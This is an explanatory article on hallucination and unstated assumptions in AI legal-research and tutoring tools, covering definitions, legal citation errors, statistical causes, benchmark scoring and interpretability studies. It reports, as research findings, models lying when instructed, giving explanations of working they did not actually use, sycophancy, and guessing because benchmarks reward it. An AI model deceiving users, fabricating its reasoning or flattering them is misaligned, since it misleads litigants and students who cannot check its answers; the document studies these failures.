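# Hallucination and unstated assumptions in AI tools for tutoring and legal work

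## How the tools produce answers, and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people have used tools built on such models to research the law, draft court filings, do homework and revise for exams. The answers are fluent and often right, but some are false, and the false ones usually read just like the true ones. A chatbot may cite a court case that never took place, or tell a student that a wrong step in a proof is correct. Such errors are commonly called hallucinations. A related failure is the unstated assumption, a condition that an answer depends on but does not mention, as when a chatbot gives a filing deadline that is right in one court but wrong in the user's.

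In both law and tutoring, the person asking is often poorly equipped to notice a mistake. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025) warns judges in England and Wales that a chatbot may be the only source of advice for some people who go to court without a lawyer, and that these people rarely have the skills to check it. Pupils are in a similar position because they are still learning what they would need to know to spot an AI tutor's mistake.

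### How a language model writes

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the next token and x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ are the tokens before it. Software then picks one of the likelier tokens, usually with a little randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A 300-word answer takes several hundred rounds.

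Suppose the text so far is "In a federal civil case, the notice of appeal is due within". A model might give "30" a probability of 0.8 and "60" a probability of 0.1 (these numbers are made up). Thirty days is the ordinary rule in US federal courts, so most writing on the subject uses "30". If the other side is a government agency, the correct number is 60, but because the model doesn't look up the rule, it will produce "60" only if the earlier mention of the agency shifts the probabilities enough.

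The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that the statements in this text aren't labelled true or false. The model therefore learns to predict a confident mistake about a statute in the same way as a correct account of it. This is why the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary warns judges that a chatbot's output is the most likely combination of words, which is "not necessarily the most accurate answer".

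After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through preference training. People compare or rate candidate answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they rated highly. This makes answers more useful and more polite, but it rewards whatever people approve of, which is sometimes the wrong thing. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that raters prefer answers that agree with them. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and code. Many current models write out long working before they reply, and they generate this working one token at a time too.

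### What a tool adds to the model

Users rarely use a model on its own. The supplier adds standing instructions before the user's text, such as to keep to US law or to offer a hint before a solution. It also builds the interface, which may show links to sources or a small notice that AI makes mistakes. Increasingly, suppliers also provide the model with documents.

The usual way to give a model source documents is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of legal research tools, describes two steps. First, a search system picks out documents that seem relevant to the question. Then the model receives the question and those documents, and writes its answer from both. For example, if a user asks what year a court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, a model without RAG relies on what it learned in training, which is plenty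 for a famous case but may be almost nothing for an obscure one. With RAG, the system first finds the case in a legal database and gives the model the date. Magesh and colleagues compare this to an open-book exam. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) notes that the "search the web" button in many chatbots is also a form of RAG.

A tool that searches documents before answering can still be wrong. The search may return the wrong pages, or pages from the wrong place or year. The model may also apply a general rule that appeared very often in its training data instead of the exception in the retrieved document. Magesh and colleagues think this risk is especially serious in law.

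General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude take questions on any subject, with or without running a search. Legal research assistants use a model together with a publisher's collection. Lexis+ AI, which LexisNexis introduced in October 2023, draws on the company's cases, codes, rules and treatises. Thomson Reuters added AI-Assisted Research to its Westlaw platform a month later, and in January 2024 released Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only guides that the company's own lawyers have written and curated. AI tutors are usually general models with instructions to teach, sometimes with a textbook or a teacher's materials to search. A well-known example is Khanmigo, which the non-profit Khan Academy launched in 2023. Tutors and legal assistants therefore use much the same technology and differ mainly in their instructions and the material they can search.

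### What the word means

A hallucination is content that an AI tool presents as fact but that is false or that the cited source does not support. If the tool refers to something that does not exist, such as a case or quotation, the hallucination is a fabrication. If the source is real but does not support the claim, or no longer does, the hallucination is misgrounding.

The "or" in that definition reflects the history of the word "hallucination", as *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) explains. Machine translation researchers first used the term for translations that had nothing to do with the original. People working on automatic summaries then applied it to anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. Once models began answering questions without a source document, people increasingly used the term for false statements.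 *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes hallucinations as "plausible yet incorrect statements". The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary uses a broader description, "incorrect or misleading results".

The same sentence can be a hallucination under one of these definitions and not under another. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies factual question answering would call it true.

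Their remedy is to make the standard explicit. An evaluator must name a reference world W (a document, a database, the real world as of some date) and a policy P for which source to follow when sources conflict. The evaluator then breaks the output y into a set of separate claims C(y) and marks each one true, false or unknown against W under P. The output is a hallucination if at least one claim is false. Unknown claims do not count. Both halves of the definition above fit this scheme. "The deadline is 30 days" is a claim about the law, and "Rule 4 says so" is a claim about Rule 4. Each can be false on its own.

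### Lies, slips and old answers

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) say a model lies when it has the true answer but gives a false one, either because someone told it to or because the falsehood serves a goal such as making a sale. They measure hallucination as 1 − P(truth) when a model is asked a question plainly, and lying as 1 − P(truth | lying intent). In one experiment they used questions that a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, nearly always got right when asked plainly and nearly always got wrong when told to lie. Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) reduced its lying to the level of its ordinary errors. This is decent evidence that lying and hallucination rely on different mechanisms, at least in a model of that size. Readers can't tell the two apart from the answer alone, which is a good reason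 to define hallucination by the output, without regard to motive.

Arithmetic errors are harder to classify. A tutor that multiplies 17 by 24 and gets 398 has stated something false (the product is 408), so under a strict reading of the definition it has hallucinated. But it has carried out a procedure badly rather than invented a fact about the world, and the student can find the error by redoing the multiplication, without an outside source. Liu and colleagues would use "hallucination" only for a wrong picture of the world and treat bad planning as a separate failure. Others also count reasoning failures and outdated knowledge as hallucinations, as does the taxonomy that *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) builds on. "Reasoning error" is a more useful name for the arithmetic mistake because it needs a different remedy from an invented fact.

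The sharpest disagreement concerns answers that used to be right. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) take a model whose training data ends in September 2023 and ask it for the latest Summer Olympics. It answers Tokyo, although Paris has since held the Games. They classify this as a factuality problem rather than a hallucination, because the answer matches everything the model had access to. Fixing a factuality problem requires newer information, whereas fixing hallucination may require teaching the model to decline to answer. The distinction is sensible for someone building models, but it is not much use to a litigant, who needs to know what the law is today and does not know when the training data ends. In the terms of Liu and colleagues, the model builder and the litigant have picked different reference worlds. If the reference is today's law, an old rule presented as current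 is false, and therefore a hallucination.

Some writers dislike the word "hallucination". *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts its use for AI with its meaning in medicine, where it is a sensory experience with no external stimulus. A text generator has no senses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses "confabulation", a term from neurology for filling a gap in memory with an invented account, without intending to deceive. That seems closer to what a model does when it invents the missing parts of a citation. But Müller and colleagues summarise a 2024 objection by Hicks and colleagues, that a hallucinating person misperceives the truth whereas a model is indifferent to it. This objection may also apply to "confabulation", because a patient who confabulates is trying to remember. Courts and suppliers have settled on "hallucination",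 and Liu and colleagues think it unrealistic to replace the word now.

### Two tests for a legal answer

Lawyers need supporting authority as well as a correct answer, so Magesh and colleagues test for each separately. Their example question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. An answer that there is no such right is incorrect, and therefore a hallucination. An answer that the right exists, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that recognised it, is correct and grounded. If the tool gives the same correct answer but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, Magesh and colleagues call the answer misgrounded. They count this as a hallucination too, because the tool falsely presents the case as support for the claim. They class a correct answer with no citation as incomplete, along with refusals, because it leaves the lawyer without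 support but contains nothing false.

Two details of the scheme affect any rate computed from it. A partly complete answer counts as correct as long as nothing in it is wrong. Also, "grounded" has its legal meaning. If the search step returns a case from the wrong jurisdiction and the model reports it faithfully, Magesh and colleagues call the answer misgrounded, although a computer scientist might call it grounded because it sticks to the document supplied.

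Suppliers have used "hallucination" more loosely, or in a way that suits them. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". Magesh and colleagues accept that claim only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. When they asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it returned a real case from the Eastern District of Virginia in which a different judge wrote the opinion.

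### Four hard cases

Court records contain all these varieties of error. *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database of court decisions by the legal scholar Damien Charlotin, sorts the errors by kind, and its labels correspond well to four types of error that any definition of hallucination has to address.

| What the answer contains | Does the source exist? | Does the source back the claim? | Is the claim good law today? | Label used by Charlotin |
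|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented case | No | No | Possibly | Fabricated |
| A real case with an invented quotation | Yes | Not in those words | Possibly | False Quotes |
| A real case cited for something it did not hold | Yes | No | Possibly | Misrepresented |
| A rule since overruled, accurately stated | Yes | Yes | No | Outdated Advice |

In the top three rows, the legal point may be correct. For example, a tool can invent a precedent for a proposition that dozens of real cases support, and a test of correctness alone would miss the invented case. In the bottom row, the source is real and says what the tool claims it says, so a citation check alone would not detect the error. Detecting all four errors therefore requires both tests.

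An invented case is a hallucination under any definition. An invented quotation attributed to a real case takes more checking, because someone has to open the opinion and search for the words as well as look up the case name. A false holding takes longer still, because the checker has to read and understand the case. Magesh and colleagues think such errors are potentially more dangerous than invented cases for this reason. Real filings mix these kinds of error. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, Charlotin records ten fabricated authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations.

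Whether stating an overruled rule as current law counts as a hallucination is contested. Lexis+ AI, for example, presented the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law, although the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022. Magesh and colleagues point out that the tool's linked citation was to a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes *Casey* and has not been overturned. Bang and colleagues would presumably excuse the error in a bare model trained before 2022, but it is harder to excuse in a research tool with a live database. The answer was false only because it claimed that the test still governs, since "*Casey* set an undue burden test" remains true as history.

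UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Lexis plans to label suspect citations in court opinions by four types: a fictional citation, a fictional case name on a real but unrelated citation, a fictional quotation, and a fictional holding. The list omits overruled law. That is reasonable for labelling citations, but using the list as a definition of hallucination would leave out a kind of error that courts do encounter. In *Lewis v. Eagle County*, a federal case in Colorado from November 2025, Charlotin logs one use of repealed law, along with four invented cases and four misrepresented ones.

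### The argument from legal warrant

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) go further in *Position*, a paper for a leading machine-learning conference. They argue that a legal hallucination is a failure of "warrant", meaning that the cited authority does not justify the claim in the situation at hand. In their main example, a user who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. The tool answers yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule does set a 30-day deadline for civil appeals, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A user who believed the tool might give up on day 35 with 25 days left. The same answer and citation would have been correct if the opponent had been a private company.

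Warrant is a relation between three things, written W(c, a, k): a claim c, an authority a, and a legal context k that includes the jurisdiction, the court, the date and the stage of the proceedings. The relation holds if the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current on that date, and has the legal weight the tool attributes to it. The last condition fails when a tool presents a dissent or a trial judge's ruling as binding law. Only consequential claims count, roughly those that might change what a user does about a deadline, a right or a remedy.

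They score the tool's choice of response separately. Depending on the facts, the tool should answer, narrow its answer, ask for missing information, warn the user, correct a false premise or decline. A blanket refusal can fail on this score. In the deadline example, telling the user only to see a lawyer avoids any false statement, but it withholds a 60-day rule that the tool could properly have stated.

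Taranukhin and Shwartz's evidence so far is a demonstration. They wrote six prompts and three answers to each by hand, then labelled the 42 pairs of claim and authority in those 18 answers. They did not test any deployed tool, and they deliberately used only real, on-topic sources in the answers. The exercise can show that the labels are usable and that an answer can pass a citation check but fail on warrant, though they acknowledge that it can't show how often this happens. They also concede that the agenda would be less urgent if warrant scores rarely changed the verdict on real systems. They respond to the objection that law is too contested for reliable labels by saying that "unsettled" should be one of the labels. They estimate that a first benchmark of 250 prompts would take roughly 125 to 250 hours of expert time.

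In the deadline example, warrant adds less to the two tests of Magesh and colleagues than it first appears to. "Yes, 30 days" is wrong for that user, so it already fails a test of correctness, and an inapplicable source already counts as misgrounding. Only cruder measures, such as whether the citation exists or is on topic, miss the error. Warrant adds a diagnosis that a developer can act on, because it separates a wrong court from a wrong date or a missed exception.

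Warrant adds more when the question is incomplete. In one of the six prompts, a tenant whose landlord will not repair the heat asks how many days there are to file a claim. "You generally have 30 days" may be true somewhere, but without a location nobody can mark it correct or incorrect, so the two tests give no result. The answer clearly fails on warrant, because no authority supports that number for this tenant and the tool should have asked where the tenant lives.

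This definition uses one word for very different errors, such as inventing a case and overlooking an exception. A database search exposes an invented case in seconds, but only someone who knows the area of law will notice a missing exception. Human lawyers overlook exceptions too, and nobody calls that hallucinating. A single rate of warrant failures would hide these differences, and Taranukhin and Shwartz themselves want each dimension reported separately. It seems clearer to keep "hallucination" for content that is false or that its source does not support, and to say that the answer to the tenant rests on an unstated assumption about where the tenant lives.

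## Why language models state false things confidently

A chatbot that gives a false birthday makes two errors. It gets the date wrong, and it answers when it could have said that it did not know. In their OpenAI paper of September 2025, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang trace the first error to pretraining and the second to the way developers test and tune models afterwards. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

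### Writing is harder than checking

Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with a simpler task they call Is-It-Valid, in which a model labels a given statement as valid or as an error. A model that writes only true statements has in effect ruled out every false alternative. Writing is therefore at least as hard as labelling, and a model that would label badly will also write falsehoods.

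Their proof turns any pretrained model into a labeller. They split all the plausible statements on some subject into valid statements, V, and errors, E. The model gives each statement x a probability p̂(x). The labeller marks x as valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise. They then test the labels on a mixture of statements, half of them true statements of the kind in the training data and half errors picked at random.

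The labeller can fail by accepting a false statement. In that case the model gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, so it will sometimes write it. The labeller can also fail by rejecting a true statement, which means that the model gives that statement very little probability. The probabilities always add up to 1, so what the true statement lacks must go elsewhere, and where false statements greatly outnumber true ones, most of it goes to false ones. Adding up both kinds of failure gives

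err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_iiv is the share of test statements that the labeller gets wrong, and δ measures miscalibration. The 2 appears because each kind of failure affects only half of the test mixture.

A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The middle term is then 2/364, or about half a percentage point. If the labeller gets 10% of statements wrong and δ is zero, more than 19% of the model's birthday answers are false.

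The result depends on δ being small, and pretraining tends to make it small. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, just as a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. The proof needs only a weaker version, in which the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold matches how often such statements occur in the training distribution. Suppose they make up 70% of the text and the model gives them 60%. Scaling their probabilities up would improve the model's predictions, and the training algorithm makes this kind of adjustment. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the training loss as those probabilities are scaled, so it should be close to zero once training has settled. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that the pretrained GPT-4 model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions,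 but less so after reinforcement learning.

A well-calibrated model can still hallucinate constantly. A model with no information about someone's birthday is perfectly calibrated if it gives each of the 365 dates an equal chance. But the software has to pick one, and the model writes it in the same unqualified form as the birthdays in its training text. The reader can't tell that the model gave the other 364 dates the same chance.

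The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors. Real data contain many, and models repeat some of them, so real error rates may be higher. Some errors also come from using a model that is badly suited to the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old type of model that predicts each word from only the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so such a model makes the same predictions for both, although one should continue with "her mind" and the other with "his mind". It will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

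A more recent example is letter counting. Asked for the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It receives the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its working, spelled the word letter by letter and got 1. Such errors matter for tutoring, and better models can remove them, but even a better model cannot work out a birthday it has never seen.

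### Facts that appear only once

For facts with no pattern behind them, Kalai and colleagues can estimate the error rate from the training data alone. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays is no help with the next person's. Count the training statements whose fact appears exactly once, and divide by N, the total number of statements. They call the result the singleton rate, sr, and prove that with at least 99% probability

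err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any of the questions.

Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, so the singleton rate is 20%. The second term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5. A well-calibrated pretrained model will therefore answer at least 18% of birthday questions falsely, if users ask about each person about as often as the training text mentions them. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be about 90 percentage points, and the formula would no longer guarantee any minimum rate of false answers.

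Single mentions matter because they indicate how many facts the training data missed, not because models forget whatever they have seen only once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only specimen of their species, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species not yet caught. In the same way, if a fifth of birthday statements are single mentions, about a fifth of future questions will concern people whose birthdays never appeared. Even a model that had memorised everything it had read would have to guess those birthdays. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm whose error rate is about the singleton rate, so for this kind of fact the estimate is close to the best a calibrated model can do.

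### Why a case citation is easy to invent

Case citations have a very regular form. *Brown v. Board of Education* is 347 U.S. 483 (1954), meaning volume 347 of the United States Reports, page 483, decided in 1954. Legal text contains so many citations in this form that a model learns it thoroughly. But the volume and page numbers are arbitrary and can't be inferred from the parties' names, so a model can produce them correctly only if it has retained that particular citation. *Brown* probably appears many thousands of times in the model's training data, while an ordinary trial-court ruling hardly ever appears.

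Academic references have the same structure, and the OpenAI paper includes a small test of them. Three chatbots without web search each gave a title for Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007. The dissertation is from Carnegie Mellon in 2001, and all three titles were wrong, though they would look normal in a bibliography.

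Legal requests probably make this worse. A lawyer often asks for a case that supports a particular argument, and sometimes no such case exists. The request still resembles the many passages in which a citation follows a legal proposition, so the model is likely to produce a citation. The user has also supplied the holding, so the model only has to fill in the names and numbers.

### Why later training does not remove the guesses

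Developers could in principle use the tuning that follows pretraining to teach models to say "I don't know" whenever they are unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of how they are tested. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining to answer. If a model has probability p of being right, a guess scores p points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is the better strategy whenever p is above zero. Developers who select models by these scores will therefore tend to select models that guess.

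"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, and saying "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question's instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, because a correct answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, and "I don't know" scores zero. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the average score for answering is p − (1−p) · t/(1−t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses one point at t = 0.5 and nine at t = 0.9. At t = 0.75 it loses 0.75/0.25, or three points, though the paper mistakenly prints two.

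| Chance that the answer is right | Average score, right-or-wrong marking | Average score, losing 3 points if wrong | Better choice under the 3-point rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | −2.80 | Decline |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | Decline |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | No difference |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |

Some human exams have penalized wrong answers this way, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also propose that tests state the confidence threshold openly and that the main benchmarks adopt this practice. A separate hallucination test has little influence if every prominent leaderboard still rewards guessing.

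Ranking models by accuracy alone can hide large differences in how often they give wrong answers. In figures OpenAI published in 2025 for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini was right 24% of the time and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%, so o4-mini ranks first on accuracy. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions and declined 1%, while the newer model was wrong on 26% and declined 52%. If each correct answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost three, o4-mini would score −201 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −56. Neither model was answering under that rule, so these scores only illustrate the arithmetic.

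The argument about incentives is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Kalai and colleagues surveyed scoring rules but did not compare models trained under different ones. Preference training also adds other pressures, such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Giving a model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive, because right-or-wrong marking still favours a guess when the search finds nothing conclusive.

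### Familiar names and unknown ones

Scoring may explain why developers end up with models that guess, but not what happens inside a model when it guesses. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They looked for features, patterns of internal activity that often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as "Texas" or "unfamiliar name", and strengthened or suppressed particular ones to see whether the output changed.

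Researchers tested a model with the name Michael Batkin, which it did not know. With the chat format turned off, the model simply continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". In the chat format, it apologised and said that it could find no definitive record of him. The difference came from a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates other features, associated with known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group. When the researchers artificially strengthened the known-answer features during the Batkin question, the model named a sport, in some cases chess.

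Something similar can happen without interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. Several of the known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. The model seems to have answered because it recognised Karpathy's name, although it did not have the particular fact. If the same thing happens with legal names, a request about a well-known judge may be more likely to produce an invented opinion than a request about an obscure judge, but the study did not test this.

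The evidence comes from a few examples in one model. The tracing method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they chose successful cases to publish. They also had to push features far beyond their normal strength to change the output, and strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They think they have found only part of the mechanism.

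A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be unreliable. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate. Claude sometimes presented a calculation, but the researchers found no internal trace that one had taken place. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer. A student who asks an AI tutor to show its working could therefore get steps that the model did not use.

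In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) suspected that models invent answers more readily when a relation, such as the one between a landmark and its country, has a simple internal structure. They asked four models about made-up people, companies, stars and buildings, with 200 questions for each of 15 relations. Asked which country the made-up "Tedoso Hall" is in, one model answered the United States. To measure how simple a relation's structure was, they took real examples and fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) from the model's representation of the subject, such as a landmark, to its representation of the answer, such as a country. The better the map worked on examples held back from the fitting, the more often the model invented an answer for a made-up subject, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. Models also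 tended to answer more accurately about real subjects for relations where the map worked well, which suggests that the structure that helps a model learn facts also makes wrong answers easy to produce.

This is a correlation across 15 relations, mostly in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Lu and colleagues say they have no direct evidence of the cause. It also fits case citations imperfectly, because a page number is presumably not a simple function of a case name, and on their account that should make a model more willing to decline to answer. Yet when models did answer questions about less regular relations, they often invented a name, such as a chief executive called Golan Vekstein for a company that does not exist. An invented name is more like an invented case than a wrong country is.

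Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the choice between answering and declining just before a model writes its first token. They took the model's score for the most likely token that would begin an answer and subtracted its score for the most likely token that would begin something like "I don't know". If the result was zero or more, they counted the model as committed to answering. This classification matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

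Across ten open models and three sets of questions, this margin was higher for the answerable question in about 81% of randomly chosen pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, so the models had some information about which questions they could not answer. Even so, they answered 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model. Nguyen and colleagues found that components in the earlier layers pushed towards answering and components in later layers pushed against it, often too weakly to reverse the choice.

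In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, declining seemed to be the default, and recognition had to overcome it. The two studies used different models, methods and questions. Many of Nguyen and colleagues' questions were unanswerable because a document lacked the necessary information, rather than because a name was unfamiliar. Both studies still suggest that hallucination is partly a failure to act on information the model already has, which is more hopeful than if the model simply lacked it. The ten models Nguyen and colleagues tested had only 3 to 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models have.

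### Whether every model must hallucinate

Some researchers argue that no amount of engineering can eliminate hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof by diagonalisation, a method from set theory. The proof lists the models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then defines the correct answers so that the correct answer to s₀ differs from h₀'s output, the correct answer to s₁ differs from h₁'s output, and so on down the list. Every model is then wrong on at least one input. Using a second model to correct the first does not solve the problem, because the second model has the same limitation.

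They also claim that every model fails on infinitely many inputs. Their printed formula selects each model only once, so it does not prove this, but it would if the list repeated every model infinitely often. Another proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever finish running. If a model were wrong about only finitely many programs, adding a table of corrections to it would solve the halting problem for every program. Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible, so the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

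These arguments show little about how often a legal or tutoring tool will err. The diagonal argument defines the "correct" answers as whatever makes each model wrong, and nothing suggests that answers in tenancy law or school algebra are determined that way. Mohsin and colleagues respond that undecidable questions come up in practice, for instance when a programmer asks whether a loop will end. That's a fair point about programming, though many actual loops are easy to analyse.

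The larger gap in the argument is that a model doesn't have to answer, whereas the halting proof allows only yes or no as outputs. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that a model could refuse, but describe this as revealing its incompleteness. Kalai and colleagues treat refusal as the solution. They describe a program that answers using a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the program never hallucinates.

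The two positions are compatible. No computable model can answer every question correctly, but a model can avoid false statements by declining often enough. Kalai and colleagues' inequality implies that an error-free model must be poorly calibrated, as their proof defines calibration, because it no longer imitates the distribution of its training text. A model also becomes less useful as it declines more questions. The practical question is how many correct answers a developer gives up to avoid each false one, and today's models differ enormously on this.

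### Rates in 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, which asks difficult factual questions in fields including law, health and software. Its net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives nothing for declining, so a model with equal numbers of right and wrong answers scores zero. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals, so a model can have a high hallucination rate while giving few wrong answers overall if it gets most questions right.

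Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, for example, had the best net score, 67, in the December 2026 results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and was right on 79% of questions at its highest setting. These figures imply that it was wrong on about 12% and gave a partial answer or declined on about 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions it did not get right on which it gave a wrong answer, was therefore somewhat above half.

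Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, but neither was among the top three for accuracy. The next lowest rate, 8%, was from LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably knows far less. A model can get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question, so the rate means little without the accuracy figure.

Language models have improved in accuracy without a matching improvement in declining to answer when uncertain. Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy in mid-2026 but 15th for avoiding hallucination, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on its release. Claude Opus 5, a later model, scored 7 points higher on the benchmark than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but it also answered more often when uncertain. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that the model's hallucination rate rose by 14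 points to 50%. The net score is partly responsible, because if a wrong answer loses only as much as a right one gains, guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess is more likely right than wrong. That corresponds to a confidence threshold of t = 0.5, which is low for a filing deadline.

Scores have still risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero. By September 2026, it had recorded scores of 44 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 43 for Claude Fable 5.1. The company replaced the question set in October and removed questions that had become too easy, so later scores are not directly comparable. But most models score lower on the new set, which makes Fable 5.2's score of 67 more striking.

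Developers' own tests also show that a model can decline to answer many questions when it knows little about the subject. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 7, 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test in 12 languages, built from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when researchers collected them. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card, the model was wrong on 12.1% of the questions and answered "unsure" on 55.2%. On SimpleQA Verified, it was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 6.5% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

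All these tests use short questions with one known answer. A legal memo or tutoring session contains many claims, and the tool may have documents to search, so these rates don't transfer directly to legal assistants or AI tutors.

### Where the statistical account stops

The formulas of Kalai and colleagues give a minimum error rate for pretrained models, but people use models that have had a great deal of further training. For those models, the account predicts an incentive to guess but not a hallucination rate. Developers may reward declining to answer to different degrees, so the account is consistent with a rate of 4% and with one above 50%, but nobody could have used it to predict which model would have which rate.

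The account also doesn't predict which questions a model will get wrong. It doesn't explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku would invent a paper for a famous researcher but decline to answer about a less famous one, or why the models that Nguyen and colleagues studied gave answers even though their internal activity indicated that the question was probably unanswerable. Scoring may have trained them to do so, but showing that would require changing the scoring and examining the models' internal activity again.

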